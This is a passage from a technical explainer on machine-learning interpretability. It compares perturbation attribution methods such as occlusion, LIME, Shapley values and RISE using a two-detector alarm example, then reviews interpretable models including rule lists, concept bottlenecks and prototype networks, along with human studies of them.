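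To write occlusion as a formula, let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ are present and the rest take their baseline values. Occlusion assigns feature $i$ the fall in output when it alone is missing:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

For the alarm $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the four subset values are

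$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = 1, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1.$$

Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion assigns 0 to both. Shrikumar and colleagues use this network to show that perturbation methods can fail where gradients do. The gradient is zero because it measures the effect of too small a change, while occlusion gives zero because it changes too few features at once.

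The same thing can happen in a photograph of two dogs if either dog alone is enough for the model to predict "dog". A larger square helps only if it covers both. Cooper and colleagues note that nobody knows in advance how large the important regions are, so their method, Hierarchical Perturbation, starts with large overlapping regions and divides the ones that matter most into smaller ones. It still changes one region at a time, so it can miss two redundant objects that are far apart.

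The opposite test adds one feature to the baseline and measures how much the output rises, $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. If either detector can trigger the alarm alone, the test gives 1 to each, a total of 2, although the output with both rises by only 1. The test also fails on the alarm that needs both detectors, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, because it gives 0 to each. A method has to test combinations of features to handle both alarms.

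### LIME

LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs, does test combinations. Its parts are superpixels in an image or distinct words in a text, and a mask $z$ records with ones and zeros which of them a sample keeps. For each sample, LIME draws at random how many parts to keep and which ones, and runs the model to get $v(z)$, the output for that mask. It gives the sample a weight

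$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\big(-D^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the altered input and the original, and the width $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls. Finally, it looks for the linear function $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(v(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients $\phi_i$. Searching every choice of $K$ parts would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits those $K$ by least squares.

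Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that no one would have suspected from its accuracy.

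The two-detector alarm has only four masks. If LIME uses each once with equal weight, the fit gives both features a coefficient of 0.5, so testing combinations fixes the failure of occlusion, but the fix depends on the weights. If each removed feature cuts a sample's weight to a tenth, the weights are 1 for the full input, 0.1 for each single removal and 0.01 for the empty input, and both coefficients fall to 0.09. As $\sigma$ shrinks further they approach 0, because the only mask on which the alarm is silent has almost no weight in the fit. Setting $K = 1$ also leaves one of two equally important features out of the explanation.

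LIME draws its masks at random, so its coefficients depend partly on which ones it drew. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this further source of uncertainty.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, fixes the weight of every combination by a rule. Written as a sum over subsets, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

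The bracket is the effect of adding feature $i$ when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $d!$ orders.

The alarm's two features can be added in either order. Whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each feature therefore receives $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 0.5$. Removing a single feature measures only what it adds when it comes last, which is nothing because the other detector has already set off the alarm.

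Lloyd Shapley derived this formula in 1953 for a problem in game theory, how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. As Sarpong and Commey set it out, he proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every $v$ with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, a condition that any model meets once the baseline output is subtracted:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset containing neither of them receive the same attribution.
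- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output, whichever others are present, receives 0.
- Linearity: if $v$ is a weighted sum of two functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

To prove uniqueness, for each non-empty set $T$ of features, let $u_T$ be the function that equals 1 when all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives 0 to every feature outside $T$. Symmetry and efficiency then require each feature inside $T$ to receive $1/|T|$. Every possible $v$ is a weighted sum of these functions in exactly one way, so linearity determines its attributions. For instance, the alarm is $u_{\{1\}} + u_{\{2\}} - u_{\{1,2\}}$, so its attributions must be $(1,0) + (0,1) - (\tfrac12, \tfrac12) = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

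Other rules give up one of the axioms. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, whereas the Shapley value weights all orders equally, and it does not satisfy efficiency. In an alarm that any one of three detectors can trigger, a detector makes a difference only when the other two are absent. This is one of the four possible subsets of the other two, so each detector has a Banzhaf value of 0.25, and the three values sum to 0.75 rather than 1. The Shapley values are $\tfrac13$ each, because each detector comes first in a third of the orders. Efficiency matters when a user wants shares of the output, but an auditor who wants only a ranking could do without it.

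A small Shapley value does not mean that a feature is weak. If ten detectors can each trigger the alarm alone, each receives 0.1.

### KernelSHAP

LIME and the Shapley value look unrelated, one a regression and the other an average over orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values exactly if it runs over all $2^d$ masks, drops the limit on non-zero coefficients, and uses the weights

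$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features that the mask keeps. KernelSHAP is this regression, run in practice on a sample of the masks. Each model run helps to estimate every feature's attribution at once, so KernelSHAP usually needs fewer runs than estimating the features one by one.

The weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, so the regression must match the output exactly at both. This means $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so completeness holds. In the two-detector alarm, the other two masks each keep one feature and have weight $\tfrac12$. KernelSHAP minimises $\tfrac12(1 - \phi_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1 - \phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$, which again gives 0.5 for each feature.

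LIME's weights fall as more features are removed, so its fit concentrates on inputs near the original. KernelSHAP instead gives nearly empty inputs as much weight as nearly complete ones, which lets it detect redundancy. With ten features, a mask that removes only one has a weight of 0.1, as does a mask that keeps only one, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's weights heuristic and show that they can violate completeness or consistency, the property that an attribution never falls when a feature's contribution grows. In the equal-weight fit above, the intercept is 0.25 and the two coefficients are 0.5, so LIME's linear model gives 1.25 for the full input, where the alarm's output is 1.

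### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispense with the regression. RISE multiplies the image by many random masks, runs the model on each result, and assigns every pixel the average score of the images in which it was visible. For an image $I$, masks $M_1, \dots, M_n$ and a pixel $\lambda$, the estimate is

$$\phi_\lambda = \frac{1}{n\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(I \odot M_k)\, M_k(\lambda),$$

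where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$ is the average value of the mask at that pixel. The map is a sum of the masks, each weighted by the score that its image received.

RISE makes each mask by drawing a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image, and shifting it by a random distance. The enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1, so they dim some pixels instead of blacking them out. Masking every pixel independently would leave far too many possible masks to sample, and would produce fine speckle, which can change a network's output erratically. RISE doesn't need the superpixels that LIME uses, which Petsiuk and colleagues argue may not capture the right regions.

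In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, while the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep, although this can't be established from the map alone.

A RISE value is an average score, so zero has no special meaning. If RISE keeps each part of the alarm's input with probability 0.5, both detectors receive 1, because the alarm sounds whenever either is present. A third feature with no effect would receive 0.75, the average over all masks. A feature's importance is how far its value lies above that average.

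Redundancy can shrink this margin almost to nothing. If any one of ten patches is enough for a score of 1, a random mask removes all ten only once in 1,024 tries. Each of the ten then receives an importance of 1, while an irrelevant patch receives 0.999. Shapley values separate them more, at 0.1 and 0, because they give more weight to nearly empty subsets. Testing combinations handles redundancy only if the method gives enough weight to the combinations that remove every copy.

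Besides the model and the input, the methods need the following choices from the user:

| Method | Choices | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Patch size, step and colour | The fall in output at each patch position |
| LIME | Division into parts, replacement for missing parts, width $\sigma$, limit $K$, number of samples | At most $K$ signed coefficients |
| Shapley values | Division into features, replacement for missing features | A signed share for each feature, adding up to the change from the baseline |
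| KernelSHAP | The same, and a number of samples | Estimates of the Shapley values |
| RISE | Grid size, probability of keeping a cell, number of masks | An average score for each pixel |

### Faithful to which removals?

People who favour perturbation methods often call them faithful because they rest on observed outputs. But they are faithful only to the set of removals performed, with a particular baseline and a particular division of the input into features. Faithful here means, as with infidelity, that the attributions of the removed features add up to the actual fall in output.

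For the two-detector alarm, occlusion's attribution of $(0,0)$ matches the effect of removing either detector alone. It also implies that removing both would change nothing, but the output falls by 1. The Shapley attribution $(0.5, 0.5)$ is exact for the joint removal and wrong by 0.5 for each single removal. If all three removals count equally, infidelity is 0.33 for occlusion and 0.17 for the Shapley values. The attribution $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ has a lower infidelity than either, at 0.11. An evaluator who tests only single removals would rank occlusion first.

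The baseline matters as much. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a subset as the average over the possible values of the missing features, given the features that are present. If the features are independent, the missing values can be drawn from the training data without regard to the present ones. If the model is also linear, running it once with the missing features set to their means gives the same result. Suppose each detector reads 1 in half of the training data, independently of the other. With both readings missing, the average output is 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to explain, and each detector receives 0.125. With the means of 0.5 and 0.5 as the baseline, the alarm's output is already 1 and both detectors receive 0. Because the alarm is not linear, using the means does not approximate the average output well, but 0 is still the correct effect of moving from those means to the input.

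Some operations don't fully remove a feature. Covert and colleagues require that the model's output not depend on a feature's value once the feature is removed. Blurring fails this test because a blurred patch still carries information about the original. Replacing the patch with a constant passes, but the resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data, which would make the model's response hard to interpret.

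Attributions also depend on how the input is grouped into features. If an engineer stores the second detector's reading in two columns instead of one, the alarm behaves as before, but the first detector's Shapley value drops from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac13$ because there are now three redundant features. If the user instead treats both detectors as one feature, even occlusion gives that feature the full value of 1, but the attribution no longer distinguishes the two detectors. Similarly, an attribution to superpixels depends on where the segmentation algorithm drew the boundaries.

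### What a linear summary loses

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subset values, but an attribution has only $d$ numbers, or $d+1$ with an intercept, so it must lose information even if every measurement is correct. Four example alarms, each with two detectors, show what is lost. The first sounds if either detector is triggered, the second sounds only if both are, the third outputs the average of the two readings, and the fourth is always on. The attributions below are for each of the two features, and the LIME fit uses the weights 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01.

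| Alarm | $v(\varnothing), v(\{1\}), v(\{2\}), v(\{1,2\})$ | Occlusion | LIME | Shapley | RISE, above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both detectors | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average reading | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Stuck on | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values and RISE, like Integrated Gradients, cannot distinguish the first three alarms, so they don't show whether one broken detector silences the system, which someone relying on the alarm would want to know. Occlusion distinguishes those three but confuses the alarm that either detector can trigger with the one that is stuck. LIME separates all four here, but a coefficient of 0.09 would fit equally well for a model whose output starts at 0.83 and rises by 0.09 for each detector.

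What the attributions omit is the interaction,

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. It is $-1$ for the alarm that needs either detector, $+1$ for the one that needs both, and 0 for the other two. A linear function of the mask has no term for it.

A user can at least learn that an interaction exists. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well LIME's linear model fits the samples and showing the result with the explanation. With equal weights on the four masks, the linear fit accounts for all of the variance in the average-reading alarm but only two-thirds of it in each of the first two alarms. A user can tell from the poor fit that the coefficients leave something out, but not whether the detectors are redundant or depend on each other, because the fit is the same in both cases.

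More detailed explanations can distinguish an alarm that needs both detectors from one that needs either. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends Shapley values to pairs and larger groups of features. This can make the explanation long, since an image with 50 superpixels has 1,225 pairs. Other methods in Covert and colleagues' survey return a set of features instead of a number for each, such as the smallest set that keeps the output above a chosen level. That set contains both detectors for the first alarm but only one for the second, where it doesn't show that the other detector would also have been enough.

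## Models built to be their own explanation

Gradient and removal methods both reduce a model to one number per feature, and quite different models can produce the same numbers. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can understand directly.

### Rudin's argument and the case for partial explanations

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behavior. If the second model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation that cannot replace the black box must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and users seldom know which ones. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, users can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

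An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misreport how the model produces them. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a simple model could use race to predict the scores fairly well even though COMPAS does not use it.

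An explanation can also be accurate but give too little detail to be useful. Rudin shows nearly identical heat maps for two classes, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", made from the same photograph of a dog. Each map shows which part of the picture the network uses, but not how the network uses it.

Rudin's case for readable models also rests on how people use predictions. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the model leaves it out. With a readable model, they would see the omission. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries independently, about 73 per cent of the forms contain at least one error. She suggests a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs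 as well.

The argument about fidelity holds against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. Many explanations answer a narrower question, and they can be incomplete without being false. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the model would have approved her loan if she had owed $1,000 less. Running the model once is enough to check this, however complicated the model is. The zero gradient of the saturated two-detector alarm is also correct, but only for small changes.

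Rudin grants part of this, and would accept many post-hoc methods under more modest names, such as "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Her objections to the loan example concern the statement's usefulness rather than its truth. The smallest sufficient change may differ from person to person, and such statements do not help anyone combine a prediction with facts outside the database. Her case is strongest for people who don't yet know what to ask. A judge who has never wondered whether COMPAS considers the current charge will not request an explanation that would reveal this, but could notice that the charge is missing from a short list of rules.

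### Additive models with pairwise terms

For tables of meaningful columns, such as age, income or blood pressure, an additive model with pairwise terms computes

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $P$ is a short list of feature pairs. A classifier then turns the sum into a probability, usually with the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-g})$. A user sees one curve for each feature and one coloured grid for each pair. To explain a single prediction, she reads off the value of each term for that person and adds them up.

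The Explainable Boosting Machine, which builds on work by Lou, Caruana, Gehrke and Hooker from 2013, learns the curves from small decision trees. It goes through the features in turn, each time using only the current feature to fit a small tree to the remaining error. The trees for each feature add up to a step-shaped curve. The method then looks for the pairs of features that would reduce the remaining error most and adds a term for each pair. A neural additive model instead trains a separate small neural network for each $f_i$. Nobody can read the weights of those networks, but a function of one variable can be plotted in full, and the plot is more helpful than the formula. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, points out that an equation can hide the fact that a model processes each feature separately, and proposes diagrams that make this visible.

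These models are readable because no term involves more than two features. The two-detector alarm needs only one pairwise term when each reading is 0 or 1, since $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. But no model of this form can represent an alarm that sounds when an odd number of its three detectors respond, even if only the sign of $g$ has to be correct.

The terms need careful reading because the same function can be divided among them in more than one way. The two-detector alarm can also be written as 0.75, plus 0.25 for each detector that responds, minus 0.25 for each that doesn't, and minus 0.25 if the two agree or plus 0.25 if they differ. At $(1,1)$ the first version gives each detector 1 and the pair $-1$, while the second gives each detector 0.25 and the pair $-0.25$, though both versions add up to the correct output. Software can select one division by requiring each term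 to average zero over the data, but this is a convention, much like the choice of a baseline for an attribution.

### Sparse trees and scoring systems

Decision trees and rule lists allow many features to act together, and stay readable by being short. The recidivism model that Rudin sets against COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by solving a special case of

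$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies training example } k] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f) \right).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of logical models, and size counts the leaves of a tree or the rules in a list. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be included. With so few rules, this model is coarse and cannot distinguish a 24-year-old from a 60-year-old with the same record.

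A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number coefficients, $\sum_j b_j x_j$, of the kind doctors have long drawn up by hand. The learning problem looks similar, with the logistic loss in place of the error count:

$$\min_{b_1, \dots, b_p \in \{-10, \dots, 10\}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log\!\Big(1 + e^{-y_k \sum_j b_j x_{k,j}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}[b_j \neq 0].$$

The label $y_k$ is 1 or $-1$, and the last term counts the items on the score sheet. Rudin gives an example of a five-item score sheet that predicts arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and the other items concern prior arrests. For someone with no prior arrests, the predicted risk is 50.0 per cent at age 22, 26.9 per cent at 30 and 11.9 per cent at 45. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7, so a prisoner or a lawyer can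 redo the calculation on paper.

Even with a short rule list, the rule that applies to a case may not fully explain the output. One list for the two-detector alarm is "if detector 1 responds, sound; otherwise, if detector 2 responds, sound; otherwise stay silent". When both respond, the first rule applies and detector 2 is never checked. If an engineer swaps the first two rules, the function stays the same, but the rule that applies now mentions only detector 2. A user who looked only at that rule would wrongly expect the alarm to stop if detector 2 failed. Reading the rest of the list would correct the mistake, but this is practical only because the list is short.

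### Concept bottlenecks

Curves and rules are little use for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. In 2020 Koh and colleagues proposed translating the input into meaningful features first. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarise the design as

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y .$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network, $c$ is the list of concept values, and $\psi$ turns those values into the prediction $y$. If $\psi$ is linear, the score is $b + \sum_k w_k c_k$. Training uses two losses. One compares the concept values with human labels, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs, and the other compares the prediction with the correct answer.

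A user can see which concepts the network detected and how much each added to the score. If the network gives "bone spurs" a value of 0.9 and the weight is 2, the concept adds 1.8 to the score. The user can also intervene by changing a concept's value. A radiologist who sees no spurs can set the value to 0, which lowers the score by exactly 1.8.

The fixed list of concepts makes the model readable but also limits it, because the model isn't designed to use evidence outside the list, though such evidence can leak in through the concept values. Some later models add a second channel of unnamed features to carry what the list misses. Madsen and colleagues describe a generative version that trains this channel to be orthogonal to the named concepts, so that it carries different information. A reader can then see how much of the output came through unnamed features, but not what those features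 mean.

### Prototype networks

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, and experts often explain a classification by comparison instead. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that recognises birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs.

The convolutional layers of an ordinary image network turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each described by a vector $z$. The network also stores prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species, which are vectors of the same length. For prototype $p_j$, it finds the most similar position and computes

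$$g_j(x) = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The score rises as the distance shrinks, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps it finite when the distance is zero. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The score for class $k$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j(x)$.

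Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Its loss penalises wrong predictions, and it is lower when each training image has some patch close to a prototype of its own species and all its patches are far from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces every prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species, so that a user can look at a picture of it. The third stage adjusts the weights $w_{kj}$ and pushes those between a prototype and other species towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "it doesn't look like a jay, so it must be a sparrow".

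The second stage moves the prototypes, which could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. The required lead is rather large. With ten prototypes per class, it is at least 13.9, while a strong match with a single prototype scores only about 4 to 6.5.

The user sees pairs of pictures with scores. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey of the field's principles and challenges, puts such an explanation into words: the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of clay-coloured sparrows. The model is readable because it can only use similarity to stored patches as evidence.

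### B-cos networks

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, need neither concepts nor prototypes. They replace the usual unit of a neural network, which computes $w^\top x$ and adds a bias, with

$$\mathrm{Bcos}(x; w) = \big(|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\, w\big)^{\!\top} x, \qquad \|w\| = 1,$$

where $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With $B = 2$, a unit whose weights point exactly along the input outputs $\|x\|$, but at a cosine of 0.5 the output falls to a quarter of that. To produce a high score for the right class, training therefore has to turn the weights towards patterns that occur in the inputs.

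For a given input, the factor $|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}$ is a constant, so each layer acts as a matrix and the whole network as the product of these matrices, $f(x) = W(x)\,x$. The contribution of pixel $i$ to class $k$ is $W_{ki}(x)\,x_i$, and the contributions add up to the class score. A network of rectified linear units without biases has the same property, as the discussion of gradient times input showed. B-cos adds alignment, so the row of $W(x)$ for a class tends to look like the object, whereas the gradient map of an ordinary network often looks like noise.

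### Cheap to read, expensive to build

Reading these explanations takes almost no extra computation, although a B-cos network needs one backward pass.

These models take extra work to build. A concept bottleneck needs training examples labeled with concepts as well as final answers. Madsen and colleagues, who work at a company that develops interpretable language models, found no suitable concept list for text on the scale they needed, so they built a pipeline that produced more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens with them. ProtoPNet needs only the species of each bird, with no labels for heads or wings, but Rudin concedes that it is harder to train than an ordinary network.

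The best short rule list or scoring system is hard to find because there are so many candidates, and in the worst case the problem is computationally intractable. CORELS found a provably optimal solution to the recidivism problem in under a minute, but it needed specially written code and a set of theorems that rule out most candidates. Post-hoc methods usually involve easier problems that can be solved with derivatives. Building an interpretable model can also take a lot of human effort. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables, trying to construct a scoring system, before an algorithm helped him finish. Rudin argues that this effort is worthwhile to avoid a flawed model in a courtroom or hospital, but acknowledges that many organisations have no one trained to do the work.

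### Faithful by construction?

Designers often call such models faithful by construction, since the explanation is part of the computation. How much of the computation it covers varies a great deal:

| Design | What makes it readable | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | No term with more than two features | Nothing, if the columns have a clear meaning |
| Sparse tree, rule list or scoring system | Few leaves, rules or points | Nothing, under the same condition |
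| Concept bottleneck | A fixed list of named concepts | How the network detects each concept |
| Prototype network | Similarity to stored patches | How the network turns a patch into a vector |
| B-cos network | A linear map aligned with the input | Why the map takes this form for this input |

In the last three designs, the explanation is exact only for the final step. A concept bottleneck can show that "bone spurs" added 1.8 to the score, but the concept's value of 0.9 comes from a deep network as hard to interpret as any other. That network may be responding to something that usually accompanies bone spurs rather than to the spurs themselves.

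The B-cos sum is exact in an equally narrow sense. For a single unit with $B = 2$, weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and input $(1, 0)$, the cosine is 0.6, so the effective weights are $(0.36, 0.48)$ and the output is 0.36, all credited to the first feature. Raising the second feature slightly raises the output at a rate of 0.96, not the 0.48 a user might expect from its effective weight, because the change also turns the input towards the weight vector and so alters the effective weights.

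Prototype networks can also leave out evidence when they explain a decision, in two ways. First, the highlighted patch may not contain everything that raised the score, because each of the 49 grid positions corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels but receives information from a much wider area through the convolutional layers. Second, a bird classifier with 2,000 prototypes has too many to show, so the user usually sees only the ten most active. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) shows that the most active prototypes may not justify the decision, because less active ones can also be necessary for it.

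### When the model's idea of similarity is not ours

"This looks like that" explains a prediction only if the two patches look alike to the person reading it. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether the network and a person agree on which patches are similar. They found that the network can rate patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look alike.

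In the first experiment, the researchers took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head of the bird. They then searched for a way to move the match elsewhere by changing each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. People could not see the change, but the network now matched the prototype to the bird's stomach with an even higher score. They did this with three networks, which still classified all the altered photographs correctly. The predictions were therefore robust while the explanations were unstable, which is the same fault that critics find in gradient maps. The model's prototypes and weights are fixed, but its explanation of a particular photograph can still change abruptly.

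In the second experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks after compressing the images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a hospital collected scans from two different machines. When they then gave the networks uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and so did accuracy, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, but their explanations still showed one wing next to another and gave no hint that the file format mattered. This is the more serious result because the explanations hid the kind of shortcut people hope they will reveal. Hoffmann and colleagues present it as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

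Unlike those two experiments, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked people to rate similarity, with 50 online participants in each study. For ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings was 0.06, practically zero. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were $-0.25$ and $-0.52$ in two tasks, neither statistically significant. Those significance levels are consistent with only about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence by itself.

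Kim and colleagues also asked whether the explanations help people judge predictions. Participants who saw a single ProtoPNet explanation believed 73 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 54 per cent of the wrong ones. In another task, participants had to pick the right species from explanations for four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. For images that the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 55 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 34 per cent with ProtoTree and 71 per cent with GradCAM, a post-hoc heat map. Although ProtoPNet's explanations take almost no computation to produce, the studies that used them took twice as long on average as those with GradCAM, 13.6 minutes against 6.9.

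Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised this design in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings, which people use inconsistently, and did not see the network's activation scores. The rectangles marking a patch can also include parts of the bird when the actual match is in the background. In their own study, they outlined the matched area more closely and asked people to choose between pairs of pictures, with "both" and "none" also allowed. They trained six kinds of prototype network on birds, cars, and a mixture of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

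Their results show that people could follow how ProtoPNet got from its matches to a prediction, but often didn't see the similarity in the matches themselves. People accepted 65.5 per cent of its prototypes as showing a relevant part of the subject, but judged only 40.4 per cent of its matches to be similar. The best network in the comparison reached 43.0 per cent on similarity. The format of the question can't explain such low figures, because in the same format people accepted up to 95 per cent of another network's prototypes. Yet when participants saw the ten strongest matches with their scores and each prototype's class number, they guessed ProtoPNet's prediction correctly 96 per cent of the time.

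That figure is less impressive than it looks, because participants could find the answer by checking which class number came up most often and with the highest scores, without judging the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues had also kept only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, this held for just 12 per cent of decisions, and people then guessed its prediction 49 per cent of the time. People can follow the weighted sum when it is short, but most of the image parts it counts as similar don't look similar to them.

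### The designers' replies

One response is to train the similarity measure better. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet's matches harder to disrupt but the model somewhat less accurate. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), from Duke University like most of ProtoPNet's designers, compare vectors by angle instead of distance and tune the training settings automatically. They report that tuning for prototype quality as well as accuracy made the prototypes much more meaningful and changed accuracy by between $-1.5$ and $+1.3$ per cent.

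Claims like this depend on how one measures meaning. *OPAL* (2026) uses two common measures on bird photographs. Consistency is how reliably a prototype lands on the same labelled body part in different images of its species, and stability is how reliably it stays there when the image is disturbed. OPAL scores 50.5 and 75.9, second best on both among the networks compared. Removing two of its components hardly changed accuracy but made both measures much worse, so accuracy doesn't show when prototypes lose their meaning. The two measures are only a partial answer to the human studies, because a prototype that always lands on a wing counts as consistent even if the wings look nothing alike.

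Human judgement is still missing from tests of these models. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) acknowledges that people would ideally judge whether prototypes resemble the input, but uses two automatic measures of visual similarity because a human study was not feasible. It reports an average improvement of 17 per cent over the best earlier network. Other designs involve people in training instead. ProtoPDebug, for example, uses direct human feedback to refine prototypes, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025). This can remove faults that someone notices, such as a prototype that marks the background, but a person looking at the pictures would not have noticed the compression traces in the JPEG experiment.

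Another response is to explain the similarity score itself. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) alters the colour, texture, shape, contrast or saturation of an image and measures how much ProtoPNet's similarity score changes. This can show a user, for instance, that a match depends mainly on colour. Because this applies a perturbation method to the opaque step of an interpretable model, the results depend on which alterations the user tests.

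## Is an unstable gradient map the fault of the method or the model?

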